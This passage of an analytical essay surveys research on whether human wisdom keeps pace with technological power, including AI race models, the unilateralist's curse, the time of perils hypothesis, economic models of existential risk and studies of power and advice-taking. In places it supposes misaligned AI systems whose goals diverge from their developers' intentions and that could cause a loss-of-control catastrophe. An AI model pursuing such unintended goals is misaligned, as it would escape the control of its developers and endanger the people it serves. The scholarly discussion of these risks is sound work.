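- People have a wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

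In a case like the easy bomb, the average person's judgement hardly matters. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, and one in a million is 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Moral education that halved this number would still leave 4,000. Bostrom estimates that this halving would cut the risk from technologies of this type by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take thousands of attackers to devastate civilisation or just one.

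Bostrom argues that protecting people in such a world would require policing thorough enough to intercept almost every attempt, and a way of making every state do its part. He describes a device worn round the neck that films its wearer all day while AI looks for suspicious activity. He acknowledges that such universal surveillance could also protect a tyranny from its opponents, and he does not say whether the world should want it.

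Whether AI is this sort of technology depends on what people can do with it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes the case for worrying about AI's spread by contrasting it with nuclear fission. Fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas anyone can cheaply copy an AI model once its developer has released the weights, the numbers that make up the model. But being able to copy a model does not mean being able to kill a million people with it. Bostrom himself thinks that civilisation might cope with a bomb that took five semi-skilled people a year to build. It would probably not cope if the same people could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions.

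Having many independent actors would be a problem even if none of them wanted to kill anyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of people who all want the common good. Each can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery or cooling the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere. Each estimates the value of the step and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Some will overestimate the value and others will underestimate it, and since one person is enough to take the step, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

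Suppose the step is harmful, with a value of −1, and each person's error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Errors are then as likely to be too high as too low, and about two thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. A person approves the step only if their error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With N people, the chance that at least one of them approves is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N. The right-hand column below shows this chance for people with better judgement, whose errors are typically half as large.

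| People able to act alone | Standard deviation of 1 | Standard deviation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |

Better judgement therefore helps a great deal, since it would take about 38 of the better judges to create as much danger as five ordinary ones. But changing the rules helps even more. If the five ordinary judges act only by majority vote, at least three of them must make the same mistake before anything happens, and the risk falls from 58% to 3% without any improvement in their individual judgement.

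Someone who cannot consult the others can still consider what being the only person in favour would mean. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be when a step is as likely to be good as bad. One of two people should go ahead only if they estimate its value at above 0.54, and one of four only if they estimate it at above 1. This is a mathematical version of the humility that wisdom researchers try to measure. The curse also works in reverse when everyone must consent, because the most pessimistic person then decides. For example, a treaty that every signatory must ratify can fail because one government misjudges it.

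The calculation assumes that people make their mistakes independently. AI developers read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so their errors probably overlap. If the errors overlapped completely, ten developers would be no more likely than one to approve a harmful step, but voting would not help them either. The people able to build a technology, and so to vote on it, are also disproportionately those who liked the idea, because people who decide early that it is too dangerous usually stop working on it.

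History does not obviously favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War against the apparent judgement of most of his peers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, adds Harriet Tubman and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis to the list, and argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and conformism already suppress too much independent action. Successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, such as Thomas Austin, the Australian landowner who released a few rabbits in 1859, believing they would do little harm. Commenters on the essay replied that technology increasingly has irreversible global effects, which makes the historical record a poor guide.

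Armstrong accepts the mathematics but thinks society often manages the problem. A chemist who forwards a promising but possibly harmful molecule does nothing wrong, because later trials exist to catch the side effects. One city is unlikely to start cooling the planet over the objections of the rest of the world. He expects the curse to matter most for extreme risks, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three groups. He seems right about where the danger lies, and this again makes the quality of the surrounding institutions more important than that of the individual.

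### Competition between careful people

Individuals and companies may also take risks that they see clearly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how this could happen in AI. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI system. Chance determines each team's ability, and each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

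A team scores 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if anybody causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The last variable is how widely ability varies between teams, which Armstrong and colleagues call μ. When μ is large, the most capable team usually wins whatever the others do, so skimping on safety gains a team little.

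In one case, no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s times the enmity, e. But with n teams, there is a 1/n chance that the team would have won anyway, and then it has made a disaster slightly more likely without gaining anything. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. At the resulting level, no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The level falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

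The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 1.

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The danger is always lowest when teams know neither their own ability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Adding teams nearly always increases the danger. The exception is when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because a larger field then makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win.

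The finding about information does not always hold. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that when states can see each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close drastically reduce safety. The paper concluded that openness is safer than each state knowing only its own capability, unless small leads decide the race. Secrecy can also undermine agreements. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modelled two firms that continuously adjust their speed and respond to each other, and found that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can build up a hidden lead before its rival reacts.

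These percentages describe an imaginary race. The highest are for teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, an attitude few real developers would admit to. But five teams with half as much enmity still run a risk of at least 60%. Economists have since reached similar conclusions from other assumptions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a certain market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI would, on average, leave them worse off.

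In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to show how large the effect could be by modelling the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering (the work of building AI systems) to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three racing companies take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results are not his own forecast. The comparison between policies is more informative. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, five times the usual amount in the model, still leaves a 54% chance of catastrophe if they can race as before.

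Fudenberg and Koh reach a less gloomy result about self-interest. In their model, a disaster ends both firms' profits and can happen only when capability has moved ahead of safety. The firms race when the danger is low, but if it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium and each firm holds back for its own sake. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues the opposite, that a catastrophe which would hit everyone equally does not affect how each player compares moving first with moving second. Which result holds depends on whether holding back lowers a player's own chance of dying in the disaster, which it does not if a rival will cause the disaster anyway.

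### Whether the real shortage is of wisdom or of good incentives

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model know exactly how much danger they are creating, and each chooses the best response to the others. A critic of the wisdom gap can therefore argue that a lack of wisdom isn't the problem, because even the wisest people available, if they ran the same companies, would either race or lose to someone who did.

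Several sources support this. When one company in Gan's model adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. Bostrom makes a similar point about pollution and other harms that build up from millions of small acts. Suppose an act saves each person some fraction of their income, and civilisation collapses if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2%, this would avert disaster only where the saving was between 1% and 2%. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an AI catastrophe of this general kind, in which people gradually lose influence over the economy and the state through ordinary incentives, without any hostile machine.

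*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some weaker evidence. Pairs of people played rival companies, and the researchers analysed the choices of 338 players. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of losing everything if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people did not play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

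Unsafe choices were, however, associated with the rival's behaviour. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was less consistent. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and the players were risking their own small payments, not other people's lives. Appetite for risk is also not the same as wisdom. Still, the results fit the view that the situation matters more than the person in it.

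Tegmark answered the objection before most of these models existed. He agrees that bad incentives cause the trouble, but regards the ability to change them as part of wisdom. When compassion was no longer enough to keep larger societies cooperating, people developed peer pressure, laws and economic systems. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in California the following February produced guidelines. Any of the scientists could have gained a lead by carrying on, but they saw this problem and used the agreement to avoid a race.

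The reply explains nothing if every failure to fix incentives counts as a lack of wisdom, because every man-made catastrophe then confirms the wisdom gap. It also makes fixing incentives sound easier than it is, because the people who would have to build the new institutions still face the old incentives. Both superpowers, for example, understood the danger of nuclear war for decades but disarmed only partly.

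But judgement also matters because people have to work out what their incentives are. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. They think supporters of racing overestimate the prize and forget that racing makes opponents race too, so racing isn't even in a country's selfish interest. According to an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, AI competition also has no finish line, and rivals quickly copy a leader's knowledge. If these critics are right, governments that race are misjudging their own interests, as the wisdom gap would lead us to expect.

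Incentives may also leave the outcome open. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and restraint are both stable at intermediate levels of danger. Two firms with the same profits and risks could end up in either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Leaders could help bring about restraint by establishing trust, or at least by convincing the other side that they will hold back if it does. Hostility, which matters so much in Armstrong and colleagues' model, also depends partly on what people value, and Russell would have recognised it as the instinct for rivalry.

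The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who hopes to make AI safe just by finding wiser executives. It is weaker against the view that institutions are what lag behind, which is roughly what Tegmark, Ord and Amodei believe.

### Defences, and failures that wisdom might not prevent

Greater power also produces better protection. Knowledge of biology that could help someone make a pathogen can also help make a vaccine, and AI systems that find weaknesses in software can help repair them. Even weapons technology has sometimes made the world more stable. Before the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned more towards striking Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis. Missile submarines, which an attacker could not expect to find and destroy, made a surprise attack much less attractive. On this view, greater capability can itself reduce danger, so safety does not depend on wisdom alone.

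Bostrom accepts part of this. A vulnerability closes, he says, when people acquire an affordable defence against it. But the defence may arrive late or be much harder to build than the weapon, and for nuclear explosions there may never be one. He recommends developing protective technologies faster relative to dangerous ones, for instance by working on the detection of disease outbreaks and avoiding work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium. Defences therefore reduce the wisdom people need at the moment of danger, but getting them built before the dangerous technologies requires somebody to foresee which technologies will protect and which will endanger, and to persuade funders to act on it.

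Even a wise developer might fail. Suppose a company has no rivals, good intentions and plenty of time, but trains a system whose goals turn out not to be the ones it intended. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats this kind of misalignment, or a malfunction, as the trigger for a disaster once society has given AI systems enough access and authority. Bostrom has a category for technologies with a hidden risk of this sort. Even well-coordinated people would go ahead with them, because they would reasonably but wrongly believe that the benefits outweighed the harms.

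The race models mostly leave out this problem by assuming that safety is achievable. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that takes every precaution has no chance of causing a disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms face no danger as long as capability stays behind safety. If nobody knows how to align a very powerful system, developers cannot make it completely safe, however many precautions they take, and removing the competition would only give them more time to look for a method.

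A defender of the wisdom gap argument can answer that wise people know the limits of their knowledge and would not build a system they could not show to be safe. This answer works only when developers can tell that they don't understand the risk. Before Castle Bravo, the developers' best methods made them confident in a wrong answer. One developer's caution also helps only if less cautious developers don't build the same technology. The claim that catastrophe is caused by the gap, and not by power alone, is therefore too strong. Some technologies could cause a catastrophe even if people judged as well as anyone could with the knowledge available to them.

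## Will safety catch up with power?

If the yearly risk of an irreversible mistake stays at 1%, humanity will almost certainly make one eventually. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every 14 years, humanity has about an 82% chance of never making one. Most people who worry about the wisdom gap hope for such a decline. This decline is the second half of the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will later become very low. Sagan and Ord expect growing wisdom to reduce the risk. Some economists think growing wealth could do it, and other people are counting on AI.

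### How far the risk would have to fall

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad examines how much depends on the hypothesis. Many people who study existential risk believe both that it is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, worth far more than, for example, fighting poverty. Thorstad argues that the first belief usually undermines the second.

He starts with a simple model, due to Ord, in which every century has the same value, v, and humanity has the same chance, r, of dying out in each. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect only four more centuries' worth of value, and at 0.1% it can expect 999. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, gains only a tenth of a century's worth, because the survivors face a 20% risk again in every later century. Even abolishing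 this century's risk would gain only one century's worth. A permanent reduction does more, but cutting the risk by 90% in every century would still gain only 45 centuries' worth.

The time of perils hypothesis changes the result. Suppose the risk is r for N dangerous centuries and then drops for good to a lower level, q. If somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, the gain is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − q)/q

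The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than v. The rest is the increase in humanity's chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future.

Take a risk of 20% for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth lowers it by two percentage points. Humanity must then get through the second dangerous century, which it has an 80% chance of doing, so its chance of reaching safety rises by 1.6 percentage points, from 64% to 65.6%. A safe future is worth 999 centuries, and 1.6% of that is about 16. The gain during the dangerous centuries adds only 0.04. (Thorstad's prose gives 160 for this case, but his table shows that 160 belongs to a later risk of 0.01%.)

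The table gives the value, in centuries, of the same reduction from 20% to 18% under other assumptions.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Making the first dangerous century slightly safer has large value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. If the period lasts 50 centuries, humanity has about one chance in 70,000 of getting through it, so a slightly safer first century achieves very little.

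Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) presents the paper as a case for optimism. This fits the models in which the risk never falls, but with a short time of perils, a higher present risk can make reducing it more valuable. If there are two dangerous centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, cutting the present risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries when that risk is 20% and only about 2 when it is 2%. People don't have to be certain of the hypothesis, since a one-in-ten chance of the case worth 160 centuries is still worth 16. But they do need some reason to expect the risk to fall as far as from 20% to 0.1%, a 200-fold reduction.

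### Growing wisdom

Thorstad points out that the usual reason for thinking existential risk is high also suggests that it will rise. People fear new technologies because they are so destructive, and future ones will probably be even more powerful. Anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain how humanity will learn to manage these technologies.

Sagan and Ord answer that humanity can become wiser. Thorstad complains that neither says much about what this would involve, why we should expect people to become dramatically wiser, or how greater wisdom would make the dangerous period short and the later risk tiny. Psychologists' definitions of wisdom partly answer the first question. But their tests compare individuals with one another, and cannot show whether humanity as a whole is getting wiser.

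In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudice declines and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad finds this hope reasonable, but thinks such moderate and familiar trends are very unlikely to reduce existential risk by a large factor.

Ord's civilisational virtues are a more ambitious version of the idea. Besides prudence and patience, they include self-discipline, compassion, stewardship, gratitude, fairness, unity and solidarity. A group can have qualities that its members lack, so humanity might become much more patient even if the average person does not. Thorstad wants Ord to explain why this would happen and how it would reduce the risk. Ord does not, so Thorstad tries out two of the virtues himself.

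Unity would help because a government that looks after only its own people ignores most of the harm that human extinction would do. If all countries acted as one, a country with 5% of the world's population would consider the welfare of twenty times as many people. For China or India, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Thorstad concludes that unity could make reducing existential risk at most about twenty times as important to governments, far less than the hypothesis requires.

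This limit is looser than it looks. Thorstad writes that many countries have at least 5% of the world's population, but only China and India do. For the United States the increase would be about 24-fold, and for Britain more than a hundredfold. He also measures how much governments would care about the risk, not how much they would reduce it. A united world would have no rival governments racing each other, and the race models suggest this alone could remove much of the danger.

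Thorstad also doubts that governments will become patient enough to protect the distant future. Many neglect future generations because elections come every few years and unborn people cannot vote. Some countries have tried to correct this with citizens' assemblies or commissioners who speak for future people, and Thorstad accepts that such reforms help, for instance with climate change. But protecting the distant future might require great sacrifices now, and he expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are. Voters do tolerate some patient institutions, such as independent central banks, which can raise interest rates just before an election. But they benefit from low inflation within a few years, while people who make sacrifices to prevent a catastrophe in the 23rd century will never see the result.

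Thorstad concedes that another virtue, or several together, might be enough. If the gains multiplied, a twentyfold gain from unity and a tenfold gain from patience would reduce the risk 200-fold, from 20% to 0.1%. Improvements on roughly this scale do happen. Commercial flying is dozens of times safer for each passenger than it was around 1970, but largely because airlines and regulators investigated crashes. People who rely on wisdom would have to name institutions that make the world safer without a disaster to learn from, estimate how much safer, and show that countries can adopt them before new dangers arrive.

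Settlements on other planets, Sagan's other hope, would not make up for safety lagging behind power. They would protect humanity against natural disasters such as asteroids, but Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at only one in ten thousand, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against an AI system that had taken over Earth, or against people able to infect everyone on Earth with an engineered disease. Settlements around distant stars might be far enough apart to be safe, but building them would take many thousands of years.

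### Whether richer people buy more safety

The economic argument is that people should be willing to give up more for safety as they get richer, even if they become no better or wiser. Another car or holiday adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. Some economists think this happens with pollution, which rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people can afford cleaner air. They call this upside-down U an environmental Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets.

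Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, applied the idea to human survival in *Existential risk and growth* (2020). In his model, some people produce consumer goods, C, and others produce safety, H. The risk at any time is

δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here δ is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety work lowers it. Doubling the output of both multiplies the risk by 2^(ε − β). If ε is 1.5 and β is 1, the risk rises by about 41%, and people have to move from making goods to safety work to keep the risk steady.

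Whether they move fast enough also depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to half if γ is 1 and to a quarter if γ is 2. According to *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, catastrophe is inevitable in the model if ε is far greater than β, or if ε is greater than β and γ is small. Otherwise humanity has a chance of surviving, and the risk rises and then falls.

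Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he has doubts about the model. The technologies people fear most, such as AI and engineered viruses, become more dangerous because of new knowledge, not higher consumption. Extra safety workers may also be unable to help until somebody invents new protective technology, which can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for pushing asteroids away from the earth could also push one towards it.

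Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the model under the same title, with technology itself as the source of the danger, and they believe the new version withstands Thorstad's criticism. A is the most that people could consume with current technology, and x is the share they allow themselves after banning risky products and paying for precautions. The yearly risk is

δ × A^α × x^β

In this equation, α measures how much technology adds to the risk, and β now measures how much restraint reduces it. In the worked example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume as much as they can, the risk doubles. If they instead keep their consumption at its old level, x halves and the risk falls by half.

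In this model, humanity can survive indefinitely only if β is greater than α and γ is greater than 1. If β is not greater than α, people cannot reduce the risk even by giving up all further growth in consumption. When γ is greater than 1, there is a limit to how much consumption can add to well-being. Near that limit, people gain almost nothing by consuming more but would still lose everything in a catastrophe, so they keep giving up more for safety.

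Trammell and Aschenbrenner ran a simulation with γ at 1.5 and technology growing 2% a year. It starts in 1949, when the superpowers first became able to fight a nuclear war, and they set the present risk at about 0.1% a year. In the simulation, society makes no sacrifices for safety until about 25 years from now, when the risk peaks. Humanity's chance of surviving for good, measured from today, is about 65%.

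This takes a great deal of restraint. By the model's formulas, people three centuries after the peak consume only about a fortieth of what their technology would allow, although they are still more than 15 times as rich as people today. The yearly risk is then about 0.04%, or roughly 4% a century. The risk keeps falling, so humanity can still have a very long future, but it will take many more centuries for the risk to reach the 0.1% a century in Thorstad's example.

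A surprising result is that faster growth makes humanity safer. If existing technologies already carry some risk, stopping progress leaves people exposed to it forever, while faster progress shortens the dangerous period by making them rich enough to pay for safety sooner. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In the latest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high.

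However, stagnation can take a very long time to end in catastrophe. If the risk is a constant 0.01% a year, the average wait is 10,000 years. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, one participant suspects that the argument for growth fails if the coming peak in risk is high enough, as it might be with AGI. They would rather increase the share of resources spent on safety than change the rate of growth.

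### When to stop using a dangerous technology

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied a case in which stopping the use of advanced AI carries no risk. In the simple model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), each year of using it makes people about 10% richer but carries a 1% risk of human extinction. People should continue until a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. Americans now value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each per year, a ratio of about 6. How long the ratio takes to reach 10 depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

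| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

When γ is 1, well-being has no upper limit, and a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable in exchange for enormous wealth. When γ is 2, no amount of consumption could take well-being above 7 on a scale where death is 0 and life in America today is 6, so even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk of extinction.

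If AI carries a 2% yearly risk instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is only 5, already below 6, so people should not use it at all. Jones made up both risk figures to show how much depends on them. But he also found that people may accept much larger risks if AI helps them live longer, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

Jones's reasoning about wealth resembles Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, but it can lead to the opposite policy. In Jones's model, each step people take with AI carries a risk, and they can reduce the total risk only by stopping, not by taking the steps faster. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, the danger comes from having a technology, so people gain by getting through the risky stage quickly. AI could be dangerous in both ways. A misaligned system might cause a disaster soon after its developers first run it, and terrorists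 might misuse a published model in any year after its release.

### The planner in the economic models

Both models assume a planner who understands the risks and can make everyone obey. The planner does not need much of Ord's virtue of patience, which gives the models an advantage over the appeal to wisdom. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, well-being a century from now counts for only about 14% as much as well-being today, and the planner still chooses enough safety to give humanity a long future.

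But the planner decides for the whole world and has no rivals. Thorstad notes that real governments have an incentive to leave the work to each other, since a country that reduces existential risk pays the full cost and gets only part of the benefit. Short election cycles and ordinary errors of judgement make the problem worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their conclusion about growth. The economic argument therefore assumes much of the judgement and institutional maturity that people who warn of a wisdom gap think is missing.

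Actual spending suggests that governments do not behave like the planner. Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure leaves out a lot, such as the income people forgo because of regulation, and measures against smaller disasters that also help against large ones.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from what Americans will pay to reduce their own risk of death. At the usual values, avoiding a 1% risk is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP annually, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he tried, his full model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year, roughly $300 billion for the United States,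 even if people place no value on future generations. In an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jones says "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

A defender of the economic argument could reply that the model predicts low spending in a society that is not yet rich enough, since the planner in the simulation also spends nothing at present. But by Jones's figures, Americans are already rich enough for large precautions to be worth the cost to them. If he is right, the low spending reflects poor judgement or poor coordination.

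Economists would therefore have to show that real governments spend more on preventing rare catastrophes as they get richer. Evidence from air pollution is not enough, because people can see and smell the pollution and much of the harm falls on the country that causes it. Economists would also have to show that precautions against AI reduce risk faster than progress in AI adds to it, as the condition on β and α requires. Wealth may also come too late. At 2% annual growth, people are only about 22% richer after ten years, and Amodei expects extremely powerful AI well before then.

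### AI as the end of the dangerous period

Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He sets the possibility aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. A commenter called Larks objected to this under Riley Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, saying that AGI is the main reason most people believe the time of perils hypothesis. Larks thought that Thorstad had argued against a straw man by leaving AGI out, yet wrote his conclusions as if he had refuted the hypothesis.

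Another commenter, titotal, replied that Thorstad was right to concentrate on the arguments most common in academic work, and that nobody had shown that an aligned AI would permanently remove nearly all risk. A smaller improvement would not be astronomically valuable. If AI permanently halved a 20% risk, the expected future would grow only from four centuries to nine. But titotal came to agree that the subject deserved more than a footnote.

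Wei Dai, a third commenter, asked what could plausibly cause a 10% risk in every century for the rest of time. Once people have discovered nearly all possible technology, new inventions will stop surprising them, and they can build defences against the dangers they know of. The risk would stay high only if some threat had no defence, or none that anyone could afford. Wei Dai put the chance of that at perhaps 20%.

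The omission matters a great deal for the wisdom gap, because AI could make the world safe before people are wise enough to do it themselves. But those who expect this would need to show that developers can align such a system before it causes a catastrophe and that it would stay reliable for centuries, and to say who would control it. A ruler who used AI to prevent every other disaster could also make a tyranny permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe too.

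Thorstad also has a prediction of his own to defend, that existential risk will stay high, if he wants to conclude that reducing it is not astronomically important. He shows that several arguments for a large fall in risk are weak, but that is not enough to establish his prediction. The risk would stay high only if people kept inventing things that could destroy them, century after century, and kept failing to find or pay for defences. He gives a reason to expect more dangerous inventions, since technology will probably become more powerful, but much less reason to think that the defences will always fall short.

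## What having power does to a person's judgement

The planner in the economic models controls the whole world and still weighs every risk correctly. Real people may judge less well once they have power. If so, power both outgrows people's wisdom and makes those who hold power less wise.

Psychologists have proposed that power makes people more confident in their own judgement, that confident people take less notice of advice, and that people who ignore advice make bigger mistakes. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) tested all three steps. The researchers acknowledged that powerful people might instead take more notice of advice, because earlier research suggested that they are good at concentrating on whatever helps them reach a goal, and good advice should help.

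### How advice improves an estimate

Suppose a university charges $30,000 a year. One person guesses $24,000 and another $34,000, so they are wrong by $6,000 and $4,000. The average of their guesses is $29,000, which is wrong by $1,000, because the errors partly cancel. If both people guess too low, the errors don't cancel, but the average is still no further off than the two guesses are on average. So if one of them can't tell who knows more, that person should usually move about halfway towards the other's estimate.

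Researchers measure how far people go with the weight on advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who starts at $20,000, sees advice of $30,000 and settles on $22,000 has moved $2,000 of a possible $10,000, which is a weight of 0.2. The weight ranges from 0 for someone who ignores the advice to 1 for someone who adopts it completely.

When people receive advice, they move on average less than halfway from their own estimate towards the adviser's, whether or not they have power. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 37% of the way when they knew nothing special about the adviser, 32% when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, and 48% when it suggested good advice. If power lowers these figures, it worsens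 the common mistake of giving advice too little weight.

### Power, confidence and accuracy

See and colleagues first surveyed 208 people who were about to start a business degree. Their average age was 28, and most still had full-time jobs. Participants rated their own confidence and power at work, such as their say over hiring and bonuses. About four co-workers per participant then rated how open that person was to other people's opinions.

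People who reported more power were clearly more confident (a correlation of 0.42), but power was only very weakly linked to taking less advice. Each extra point on the six-point power scale went with a drop of 0.05 points on the six-point scale for taking advice. Even this result appeared only after See and colleagues adjusted for gender, how long the co-workers had known the person, and whether they thought the person was a good leader. Without those adjustments, the correlation was −0.09, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

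In the second study, 63 students estimated tuition fees at seven American universities and then saw another student's answers. Those who generally felt more powerful put less weight on the advice (a correlation of −0.33). But neither study can show that power came first. Confident people may be better at gaining power and also less interested in advice.

See and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which they made randomly chosen participants feel powerful. In the first, 254 adults estimated how much money was in each of three photographed jars of coins. They then spent about two minutes writing about a time when they had power over someone, a time when they lacked it, or, in the control group, what they had eaten over the past three days. After rating their confidence in their estimates, they saw another person's answers and could revise their own. The other person's answers were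 the correct amounts, rounded to the nearest dollar.

The second experiment used the tuition question with 126 students and had no control group. This time the advice came from students who had answered the question earlier, so it contained ordinary mistakes.

| What people wrote about | Weight on advice | Confidence in first estimates (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin jars: having power | 0.19 | 4.32 |
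| Coin jars: meals | 0.26 | 3.96 |
| Coin jars: lacking power | 0.28 | 3.90 |
| Tuition: having power | 0.19 | 3.78 |
| Tuition: lacking power | 0.25 | 3.18 |

In the coin experiment, people who wrote about having power differed from the control group, but people who wrote about lacking it did not. This suggests that power makes people less receptive, rather than that powerlessness makes them more so. Confidence statistically accounted for about half of the effect in the tuition experiment, but only a small part of it in the coin experiment.

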